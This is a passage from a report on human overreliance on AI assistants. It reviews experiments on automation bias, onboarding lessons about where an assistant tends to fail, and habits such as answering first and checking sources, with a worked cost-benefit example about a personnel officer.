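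They also changed their answers, for any reason, about half as often (6.5% of trials compared with 11.6%). Much of the advantage could therefore come from a general reluctance to switch rather than an ability to tell good advice from bad. Since the researchers chose right and wrong recommendations at random, a participant who ignored all advice would have lost nothing on average and looked immune to automation bias.

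The reported rates of rejecting correct advice were almost equal, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept correct advice. However, these figures may not measure rejection. The researchers say they used only the five easier rounds and kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 civilians who each did five such rounds, with AI advice in 45% of them, would produce about 1,580 trials before any were excluded, and the analysis contains 1,592. The cadets' numbers match in the same way. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the first answer. If so, participants who were right from the start, saw correct advice and kept their answer were counted as rejecting it.

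Unlike the civilians, the cadets did respond to how well tested the source was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when it was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians' rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. This is a sensible habit and the study's best sign that the cadets had learned something useful, although the description didn't show whether a particular recommendation was right. The difference may only mean that the cadets read the descriptions more carefully.

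The comparison is hard to interpret because West Point selects its students before it trains them. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, which is barely better than chance. People who can't do a task, or aren't trying, have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability. The groups also differed in sex and field of study. The civilian data come from a 2022 survey reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), while the cadets took part in May 2025, after three more years in which to encounter AI tools. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little, because the aircraft task requires no knowledge of technology and the average person has learned little about AI in the meantime.

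The adjusted model does not support the idea that lessons about AI gave the cadets their advantage. If they had, participants who knew more about AI should have followed wrong advice less often, but a participant's background in AI made no detectable difference. The index of AI background may have been too crude to show one, because it combined two quiz questions with reports of experience and familiarity. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier work also suggests that a little knowledge can make people more prone to automation bias before more knowledge makes them less so.

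Cadets scored slightly higher than civilians on the study's index of trust in AI, 0.61 compared with 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the difference in behaviour. Cadets were also more excited about AI, more worried about its dangers, and less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the comparison as a finding about training. But Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot definitively prove that training made the difference, and Horowitz told Defense One only that such training "could be effective". He added that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole. The academy could test the idea by teaching the AI material to a randomly chosen half of a class one term before the rest, and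 giving everyone the aircraft task in between.

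## Teaching people where an assistant tends to fail

Most of the courses described so far taught people about AI in general. A trainer can instead teach them where a particular assistant goes wrong in their own work. The aim is functional specificity, which means trusting the assistant to different degrees on different kinds of task. Such lessons suit non-specialists like the personnel officer because she only has to recognise what kind of question she is asking, which she can do before the assistant replies, and doesn't have to judge the answer itself.

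### From marked answers to a lesson

The trainer needs a record of how the assistant performs on her trainees' own questions, because published test scores describe other people's. She can build the record and turn it into lessons as follows:

1. Collect a month or so of real tasks from the trainees, leaving out the names of the people concerned.
2. Give the tasks to the current version of the assistant and have specialists mark the results. Since an answer can be partly correct, they should agree beforehand on what counts as an error, such as anything that would lead to a wrong decision.
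3. Sort the tasks into groups that a trainee could recognise without knowing the answer, and work out the error rate in each.
4. Before the trainees see the record, ask them how many answers out of 100 they expect to be wrong in each group.
5. Write a plain rule for each group in which their guesses are far too low or far too high.
6. Show them both good and bad answers from those groups.
7. Test them on new questions, including some that resemble a taught group but fall outside it.

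The sorting in step 3 takes the most thought. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a group is worth teaching:

Coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers

Error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

A group called "complex problem solving" might have high coverage and still be useless, because it would also contain many questions the assistant gets right. How high the error ratio should be depends on the stakes. Stringham and colleagues note that a ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, may seem too low for a warning in some settings but could justify one in medical diagnosis.

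For step 6, a trainer can borrow the lesson format from *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The learner does one task from the group with the AI's answer available, then finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the rule, how accurate people and the AI each are across the group, and a gallery of further examples. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong. When the AI's answer is wrong, the lesson works like a planned failure in simulator training, except that she also learns which tasks to expect the same failure on.

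### An example with four groups

Suppose the trainer collects 200 tasks from the personnel office, and specialists find errors in 42 of the assistant's answers. The trainees' guesses are close together, so the table gives only the average.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Wrong answers | Error rate | Trainees' guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | 80 | 8 | 10% | 12% | Undertrust, 2 points |
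| Current limits | 40 | 12 | 30% | 25% | Overtrust, 5 points |
| Exceptions for people with two jobs | 40 | 20 | 50% | 15% | Overtrust, 35 points |
| Shortening letters | 40 | 2 | 5% | 30% | Undertrust, 25 points |

Across all 200 tasks, the trainees expect about 19% of the answers to be wrong, and 21% are, so their trust looks well calibrated overall. But their guesses are very inaccurate for exceptions and letters, so the lesson time should go to these two groups of tasks.

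The rule for exceptions might be "If the person has more than one job, don't pass on the answer until the agency has confirmed it." The rule for letters might be "Let the assistant shorten the letter, and read the result once before you send it." The second rule prevents few errors, but it saves time for staff who have been rewriting every letter by hand.

The trainees already have a fair idea of how often the assistant gets limits wrong, so a lesson on limits would add little.

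Stringham and colleagues' measures would also put exceptions first, with 48% of all errors and an error ratio of 1. Current limits have a ratio of 0.43, just below the threshold of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues used in their analysis. Letters would never qualify, because the measures only identify tasks on which people might rely on the AI too much. To find tasks on which trainees rely on it too little, the trainer needs their guesses.

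Forty tasks in a group are enough here because the gaps are so large. With 20 errors in 40 tasks, the true error rate could plausibly be from 34% to 66%, which is far above the trainees' guess of 15%. With three errors in ten tasks, it could be from 7% to 65%, so the trainer should collect more tasks before writing a rule.

### Experiments with onboarding

Researchers call this kind of teaching onboarding, and work on it began before today's chatbots. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) used a machine-learning model to develop tutorials about deceptive text. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) objected that this line of work chose examples without considering what the learners could already do. Their algorithm picks examples by how much each should improve the decisions the person and the AI make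 together.

They tested it on 150 crowdworkers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. People could answer each question themselves or hand it to a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 worked through nine examples with feedback and wrote down a lesson from each, such as that the AI was bad at questions about football. They then took a 15-question test in which they had to decide whether to use the AI's answer before seeing it. Another 50 had no training but could see the AI's answers before deciding.

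The two groups did about equally well, scoring 58.2 and 57.6 out of 100 on a measure of how closely their answers matched the correct ones. The untaught group could see the AI's answers, so the teaching may have helped more than this comparison shows. Judging by the lessons people wrote down, only 25 of the 50 had worked out which topics the AI was good and bad at. Those 25 scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half, though this may be partly because they were more careful workers in general. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, such as saying the AI was good at questions about "people" when it was good at questions about musicians.

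In a 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues therefore gave learners ready-made rules. An algorithm looked for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. In one task, online participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Before the lessons, they read on a card that the AI was right on 78% of the images overall, 62% of those with one to four traffic lights, and 90% of those with more than five. When working with the AI, people who had this training were 5.2% more accurate than people who had none.

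In the other task, participants answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chatbot model. The model was right on 69% of the questions. The onboarding made no difference in this task.

Stringham and colleagues investigated why the lessons failed with a language model. One likely reason is that the rules were poor. They took groups of questions that several models were known to answer poorly and scored, from 1 to 5, how well automatically written descriptions matched each group. The 2023 method never scored above 3.25, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. Giving GPT-4o a list of the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better, with scores close to 4 for some models. A trainer who uses a language model to draft rules should still check each one against the marked answers.

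The other reason is that the 2023 study scored people's final answers. Someone who rightly decides not to trust the AI on a statistics question may still get it wrong because she doesn't know any statistics, but with the traffic lights, people could look at the photograph again. Stringham and colleagues therefore reused the 2023 rules and many of the same questions, but asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lessons, 18 of 20 participants were better at anticipating when the AI would be wrong.

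That is encouraging but weak evidence. The study had no untrained comparison group, and participants saw the same 20 questions before and after the lessons. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends after most crowdworkers in a pilot had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously. Participants without graduate training in computer science improved more than the others (by 0.20 versus 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1), which is a hopeful sign for non-specialists.

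Some rules also made people worse at anticipating the AI's errors. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think people applied rules to questions that didn't clearly fit them. Similarly, an officer who has learned to doubt answers about people with two jobs might start to doubt answers about people who have changed jobs, and a test will reveal this only if it includes questions about job changes.

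### Disclosing a limitation without a rule

Many organisations do something simpler and just tell users about a weakness of the system. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK who were not selected for medical expertise. The AI estimated from photographs whether skin lesions were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning they published their hypotheses before collecting the data.

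Everyone read about the AI, including its overall accuracy, and then received one of five introductions. The low-information group saw no example predictions. Three other groups each saw two examples, which were both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The limitation group saw one confident and one unconfident example, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

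Each participant then judged 15 of the AI's predictions, each shown with a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five sets of cases, which differed in how often the AI was right. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy from 0 to 100, but never learned which predictions were correct. They also filled in a 30-statement trust questionnaire before and after the task.

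Ventura and colleagues expected the limitation group to be the best calibrated. People in this group had just watched a change of brightness disrupt the AI's predictions, yet they trusted those predictions slightly more than the low-information group, who had seen no examples. Their trust ratings were about 73, compared with 67, and their estimates of accuracy were higher by a similar amount. Perhaps the disclosure made the developers seem honest, though the experiment did not test that.

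Whether the disclosure changed calibration depended on which of six measures of the AI's performance the researchers compared the ratings with. The limitation and low-information groups differed reliably in how far their trust ratings were from the AI's measured performance on three of the six measures, and in how far their accuracy estimates were from it on four. The researchers found no effect of the introductions on the trust questionnaire after adjusting for differences between people, such as how readily they already trusted AI. Confident and unconfident examples did not lead to different ratings either.

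The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. An earlier study that Mozannar and colleagues cite in their 2021 paper supports this. Telling people a model's accuracy affected their trust, but the effect faded quickly once they saw the model at work. In the skin-lesion experiment, however, the difference was small for trust ratings, where the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%. The difference was much larger for calibration (30.6% and 3.2% on average), but part of it comes from how calibration was calculated. Calibration was the distance between a person's rating and a yardstick, and several of the yardsticks differ from one set of cases to another, so that distance would vary with the set even if everyone gave the same rating.

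Ventura and colleagues also found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but participants got no feedback and the statistical models could not reliably test for improvement.

People learned about a weakness from the demonstration but had no way to tell which of the 15 predictions it affected. With a rule about people with two jobs, the officer knows which answers to doubt. The experiment is therefore better evidence against general disclosures than against lessons on which kinds of task an assistant tends to fail at. It also measured only what people said, since nobody had to accept or reject a prediction.

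### The claim that moderate familiarity is best

Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) write in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that novices tend to reject AI, very experienced users may rely on it too much, and people with moderate knowledge have the best-calibrated trust. They conclude that education should bring people to a moderate level of knowledge.

The source cited for this pattern is *Modeling public trust in AI cognitive capabilities* (Alruwaili, Alasmari and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 400 adults recruited through academic and social channels. Respondents who rated themselves more familiar with AI were more confident in its ability to make simple decisions, make complex decisions and recall information. The survey didn't compare respondents' confidence with how well any AI performed, as its limitations section acknowledges, so it can't show whose trust was well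 calibrated. Its remarks about sceptical novices and reliant "power users" are speculation based on a chart of respondents' familiarity with AI.

Two findings mentioned earlier don't fit this pattern well. Horowitz and Kahn's work suggests that a little knowledge can increase automation bias, and novice ChatGPT users said they accepted its answers at first.

Haritz and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that specific understanding matters more than exposure. They cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which, after lessons on machine learning, people relied on models that performed well and were more cautious when the output was uncertain or flawed. The experiment comes much closer to measuring calibration than a survey of confidence does. Haritz and colleagues' own teaching framework, in which school pupils use, modify and build simple models, has not been tested as a way to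 calibrate trust.

A single level of familiarity cannot describe the trainees in the four-group example, because they can estimate the assistant's errors on limits to within five points but misjudge its errors on exceptions by 35 points.

### New versions and rare errors

These lessons may expire when the vendor replaces the model, and Stringham and colleagues' data suggest that this can happen quickly. They examined errors on 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the 49 curriculum standards the problems tested. GPT-3.5-turbo was wrong on at least one problem in three (an error ratio of at least 0.5) for five standards. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, was wrong that often for only one. (These counts leave out a standard on which accuracy was 0%.) At least four of five lessons written for the older model would have been out of date for the newer one. Both models are now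 old, so their particular weaknesses are of no use to a trainer today.

An outdated lesson can lead people to trust an assistant too little or too much. If a new version handles exceptions well, the officer will keep phoning the agency unnecessarily, and if it has a new weakness, she may assume that her list of rules covers it. None of these onboarding experiments changed the model after the lessons, so they don't show how easily people give up an old rule.

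When a new version of the assistant makes the rules out of date, the trainer can reuse the 200 tasks and the specialists' correct answers. The specialists mark the new version's replies and correct the answer key only where the law has changed. Only groups whose error rates have changed need a new lesson. If each rule carried a date and a version, staff would know when to stop relying on it. Where the vendor changes the model without notice, the trainer could rerun a small sample every month, although a sample of 20 would reveal only a large change.

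Rare errors are a more serious problem. In Stringham and colleagues' analysis, GPT-4o's one weak standard accounted for only 11.2% of its errors, so even a perfect lesson on it would not have addressed the rest. In 2021, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag also found only a few small weak areas in a leading question-answering model. This was one reason they simulated an AI that failed on whole topics, so their learners saw a much clearer pattern than they would be likely to see in a good real system.

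Suppose a future assistant is wrong on 2% of the personnel office's tasks. A record of 200 tasks would contain about four errors, and if each came from a different group, the trainer would have no pattern to teach. If all four concerned people who had moved from abroad during the year, she might have found one, and she could collect more questions of that kind to make sure. Sorting the tasks another way may also reveal a weakness she missed the first time. Some errors will remain scattered however she sorts them. The officer can't predict these errors from the kind of question, so she has to decide what to check by how much damage a wrong answer would do.

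## Relying on answers one cannot check

The students in the Berlin spacecraft simulation had two advantages over the personnel officer. They soon found out when they had chosen a wrong repair, and they could diagnose faults themselves, so they knew what it meant when a reading contradicted the aid. The officer may never learn that she forwarded an outdated earnings limit, and she will catch few mistakes by rereading the answer.

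Planned failures will therefore probably do less for non-specialists. Suppose a trainer gives the officer ten answers about benefits, three of them wrong, and reveals the errors afterwards. She learns that such answers are sometimes wrong and that the wrong ones read just like the right ones, so she can apply the lesson only by trusting all such answers less. In signal-detection terms, the exercise shifts her criterion (c) without improving her discrimination (d′). It may still be worthwhile if it leads her to check the handbook, though she then has to know how to use what she finds there. This is an inference from how the exercise works, because the Berlin researchers ran it only with people who had learned to diagnose the faults.

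### Saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people who cannot judge an answer decline to give one when an AI is available. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could leave any question unanswered, and some could also consult a language model.

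The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time. Three better-known models often answered most of them correctly, though all three failed on the hardest. The results therefore show how people behave when an AI assistant is wrong and nothing on the screen reveals it, but not how often assistants are wrong.

In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new participants, using stored wrong answers. This time people declined to answer 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it.

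The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results of the experiment in which participants got a reminder of these terms at every question. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct answers and declined questions.

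| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Correct | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

Without money at stake, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. On balance, 30 of those points replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a correct answer that people would have given without the AI. Across all three experiments, people with no money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that asked about it, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100.

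Money made people somewhat more careful. In the experiment shown in the table, they asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, declined more often, and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this. Still, under the payment terms, someone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing, while the average participant with the AI would have lost about 36 cents and the average participant without it 3 cents.

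The advice affected people even when they had not asked for it. In the last experiment, it appeared automatically. When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 1% of questions, compared with 35% without the AI.

The experiments didn't measure how reliable participants thought the AI was, so they can't distinguish overtrust from a reasonable bet that went badly. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, since the advice was usually wrong. But participants got no feedback and didn't know this, and someone whose chatbot usually gets film questions right had some reason to expect the same here. The researchers also say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the advice is usually correct. If it does, much of that change would be an improvement.

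The paper is a preprint, and peer reviewers had not yet assessed it when Capraro discussed it with IBM Think.

### Puzzles people could have solved

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions whose answers people can check by thinking, unlike a question about the colour of a uniform in a film they haven't seen. The two Wharton School researchers ran three experiments with seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In puzzles of this type, a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents as the price of the ball, but the answer is 5.

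Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, a laboratory study of 359 people, those without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without the assistant, although about half of its answers were wrong.

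Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is solid evidence that wrong advice did harm, because they randomly assigned who got the assistant and when it erred. The evidence about scrutiny is weaker, because these figures don't distinguish people who worked through a wrong explanation and found it convincing from people who copied the answer without checking it.

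The third experiment, run online with 450 people, is the most useful for a trainer. Some participants earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right.

| When they opened the chat | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
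| d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |

The last row is approximate because it applies the earlier formula to the pooled percentages, but the improvement is large. People followed less of the wrong advice and slightly more of the correct advice, so they had become better at telling the two apart.

The officer would not get the same benefit. Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which of them mattered. Pay without feedback achieved much less in the film experiments, which suggests that feedback mattered, but effort could also improve people's answers to the puzzles in a way it could not for the film questions. On a puzzle that everyone answered without the assistant, people with pay and feedback were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the others. People could evidently do better when they had a reason to try harder. The officer gets no feedback, and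 she can't work out this year's earnings limit by thinking harder.

### A plan with a step missing

The film buffs and puzzle solvers were at least shown the wrong answer. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied omissions instead, in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. Participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event, and could consult plans written by GPT-4. The researchers had deleted one key step from each plan.

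People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. The instructions had warned them that such systems can make mistakes and suggested they consider checking important information. In a second experiment with 300 people, the researchers chose at random who received advice. Those who received it became more confident in the AI and in themselves.

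Most adults know roughly what a dinner party involves, so the participants could probably have noticed if a plan for one left something out. The officer has no similar knowledge of which forms a claim needs when the assistant lists them. A longer and tidier list may only make her feel better prepared.

### Specialists, non-specialists and self-knowledge

If non-specialists rely on AI more than specialists do, it could be because they are worse at spotting its errors or because they are more willing to follow it in general. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 non-tutors recruited online. Participants read guidelines on effective praise, then judged whether tutors' remarks to a student met them. The AI's verdict was correct for 16 of the 20 remarks in each round.

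Chen and colleagues report that non-tutors were wrong on 74.4% of the remarks the AI got wrong, compared with 66.0% for tutors. But non-tutors also made fewer mistakes when the AI was right (13.1% compared with 19.5%) and were more accurate overall (74.7% compared with 71.2%).

These averages include a round without any AI, in which both groups got about half of the corresponding remarks wrong. Without that round, the overreliance rates are 79.6% for non-tutors and 69.6% for tutors, and the underreliance rates are 10.8% and 18.1%. Discrimination is then about 0.41 for non-tutors and 0.40 for tutors. The tutors were more reluctant to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. Since the AI was right 80% of the time, their reluctance lowered their scores, and either group would have done better by following it every time.

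The study is a poor test of expertise, however, because the tutors did no better than the others when working alone (69.6% compared with 71.4%). Experience protected people considerably in the mammogram study described earlier, where it meant more than 15 years of practice.

A non-specialist may also benefit from knowing how little she knows. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), 732 people estimated the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Some saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers had told them that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

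The researchers used photographs without AI estimates to measure each participant's ability and self-knowledge. Ability was the share of photographs on which the participant leaned toward the correct answer. Self-knowledge was how close this share came to the participant's average confidence. Someone who is 75% confident on average and right 75% of the time has perfect self-knowledge by this measure, while someone who is 90% confident and right 65% of the time is off by 25 percentage points.

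Among people of equal ability, those with self-knowledge one standard deviation better gained 20% more from the AI. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most, but people with low ability also tended to have poorer self-knowledge. Caplin and colleagues estimate that if everyone had judged their own accuracy correctly, the AI would have narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much as it did.

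Caplin and colleagues randomly assigned the AI but not self-knowledge, so people who judge their own accuracy well may also be more careful in other ways. Their AI also gave a percentage that matched how often it was right, whereas the officer's assistant gives her two confident paragraphs. A trainer could have staff answer 20 benefits questions alone, state their confidence and then compare it with their score. That exercise would be easy to run, but the researchers did not train anyone, so their experiment doesn't show that it would change how people use an assistant.

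### Habits a course can teach

An afternoon course can teach the officer what to do with an answer she can't judge, even though it can't make her a benefits lawyer. Five habits seem worth considering. Only one of them, answering first, is supported by a randomised trial, and that trial didn't test the form of the habit she would need most.

#### Answer first, or write "I don't know"

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups and analysed the results of 218. The trainees read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, each from four options. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched the ones an expert panel had agreed on. One group answered, saw an AI recommendation, and then gave a final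 answer. Another saw the recommendation first, answered, and then could reread the scenario and revise. The third had no AI. Half of the recommendations were misleading, though professionally worded.

| Final answers | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

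Among people given misleading advice, the odds of a correct answer were 1.912 times as high for those who had answered first (95% confidence interval 1.413 to 2.589). They did about as well as the group without AI, so answering first seems to have prevented most of the harm.

With good advice, the two AI groups did not differ significantly (odds ratio 0.821, interval 0.598 to 1.128), but the result is compatible with a substantial loss as well as a small gain. People who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up when the AI is right.

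This uncertainty matters most when the assistant is usually right. Taken at face value, the percentages in the table imply that answering first raises accuracy by 16.2 points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 1.0 point when the advice is right. On those figures, the habit improves overall accuracy if the assistant is wrong more than about 6% of the time. If the true loss with good advice is larger, the assistant would have to be wrong much more often for the habit to help. The assistant in the trial was wrong half the time, which favoured the habit.

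Yan did not publicly preregister the analysis, and participants could not question the scenarios' fixed recommendations further. The procedure also made participants answer in a set order, as software at work might, but without that requirement the officer would have to keep to the order herself when she is busy. A follow-up two weeks later included no AI advice, so it could not show whether anyone had kept the habit.

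The trainee teachers could form a view because each scenario contained the relevant evidence, but the officer's first answer about an earnings limit is "I don't know". If she writes that down before she opens the assistant, it might remind her afterwards that her new confidence comes entirely from the assistant. This is a plausible response to the film experiments, but Yan's trial provides no evidence on whether it works, because participants had to choose an answer every time.

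#### Ask for claims that an outside source can settle

The officer cannot easily look up whether someone will keep his allowance, but she can ask the assistant which figures, dates and rules its answer depends on. She can then check a claim such as "the limit is 600 euros a month from 1 January, under section 12" against an official page. None of the trials discussed here tested this habit. The assistant may also invent a section number, so she can use the claims only as a guide to where to look.

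Asking an assistant to explain its reasoning is a poor substitute for checking its answer. When Chen and colleagues added written reasons to the AI's verdicts, people followed more of the wrong verdicts as well as more of the right ones. Their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they took longer. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Novices have little knowledge to test an explanation against, and the explanation can make an answer more persuasive whether or not it is right.

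#### Consult the source

The officer should find the official page or handbook herself, because the assistant's summary of it could repeat the original mistake. Some of the Berlin students opened every reading and still misread the decisive one, so she should write down the figure she finds before comparing it with the assistant's. If the two differ, she should use the source's figure, as long as the source is current and covers the right allowance. A course has to teach this explicitly, since people who see a contradiction sometimes trust the assistant over the source.

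No trial has tested this habit with non-specialists either. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether the people who rejected the AI's advice had looked elsewhere, so we can't tell from their experiments how much doing so helped. Looking elsewhere should work well for a published limit but badly for an exception that requires legal interpretation.

#### Pass the question to a specialist

For exceptions, the officer needs someone who knows the law. She should send the specialist the facts of the case and withhold the assistant's answer until the specialist has reached a view. The mammogram study suggests that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced specialists, and Yan's results also support making an independent judgement first. Whether teaching staff to refer questions leads to better decisions remains untested.

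Staff also need to know who the specialist is, what to include and how long a reply takes.

#### Leave the question open

Sometimes the right reply is "I can't confirm this yet, so please don't change your hours until the agency answers." The film experiments show how easily people give up this option when an answer is available. Money made people with the AI somewhat more willing to decline, but they still declined at most 8% of the questions. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that teaching people how and when language models fail might help, but they did not test this.

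An employer can easily discourage this habit. If the officer's manager counts how many enquiries she closes in a day, leaving a question open lowers her count immediately, while a wrong answer may never have consequences for her.

### When a check is worth its cost

The officer can't look up everything, and she shouldn't try to. A check pays when:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss from an error > cost of the check

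Suppose the assistant is wrong on 5% of one kind of question, and an uncaught error costs the people involved 400 euros on average. The officer's own check catches half of the errors, so it is worth 0.05 × 0.50 × 400 = 10 euros. If it takes 12 euros of her time, it isn't worth doing. A specialist's check catches 95% of the errors, so it is worth 0.05 × 0.95 × 400 = 19 euros. It costs 18 euros, so the referral is just worth making.

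The same figures can be set out as total costs per question:

| Choice | Cost of the check | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the answer unchecked | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Officer checks it | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Specialist checks it | 18 | 1 | 19 |

The colleague could also leave the question open and wait for the agency's letter. This is the cheapest option if the delay and inconvenience cost less than 19 euros.

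With these figures, the officer's own check is never the best option. It is worth its cost only when the assistant is wrong more than 6% of the time, and at that error rate the specialist is the better choice, because the specialist catches enough extra errors to justify the extra 6 euros. Her own check makes sense if no specialist is available, or if a better method raises the share of errors she catches above 60%. Just rereading the answer might catch one error in 20, which is worth 1 euro.

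The differences in the table are small, and rough estimates could easily reverse them. If the assistant is wrong on 4.5% of questions instead of 5%, the specialist is worth 17.10 euros, which is less than the fee. The rule is more useful for comparing kinds of question that differ greatly. In the example from the previous section, the assistant was wrong on half of the questions about people with two jobs. If an error there also costs 400 euros, the specialist is worth 190 euros. For shortening letters, where errors are rare and might cost 5 euros each, the specialist is worth about 24 cents.

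The rule also assumes that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Checks do this whenever the officer misreads the handbook or a specialist misunderstands the case. Including these mistakes gives a fuller version:

value of a check = (error rate × share of errors caught × loss) − (share of right answers × share of those overturned × loss)

If the assistant is right on 95% of questions and the specialist wrongly overturns just one in 100 of those right answers, with each mistake also costing 400 euros, the value of the check falls by 3.80 euros to 15.20 euros. That is less than the specialist costs. When an assistant is usually right, even a careful checker has many more chances to overturn a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

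The officer should take the error rate from the marked record of her office's own questions rather than from memory, because learned carelessness would lead her to put it too low. To measure what share of errors each kind of check catches, the trainer can mix known errors with correct answers, have people check them in their usual way, and count the errors they catch and the correct answers they overturn.

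The loss needs just as much care, because the officer spends the 12 or 18 euros while her colleague bears most of the 400. If each person considers only her own costs, staff will check too few answers. The employer should therefore set the loss for each kind of question, including what the colleague stands to lose, and give staff time for the resulting checks.

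## Help built into the assistant, compared with training

The personnel officer may use the assistant for years after a single course. The Berlin experiments gave little reason to think that a planned failure protects people for long. Lessons on where an assistant goes wrong become outdated when the vendor replaces the model, and staff who join later have never had them. A designer could therefore argue that the software should instead prompt people to take care when they read an answer. Users would not have to remember the lessons, and one update would reach all of them quickly.

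This argument is strongest for non-specialists, because the software may have information they lack, such as whether other language models give the same answer, and could show it on the same screen.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi and colleagues tested a signal of this kind in a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had already been trained in AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions and, for each recommendation, a numeric accuracy rating with a coloured light.

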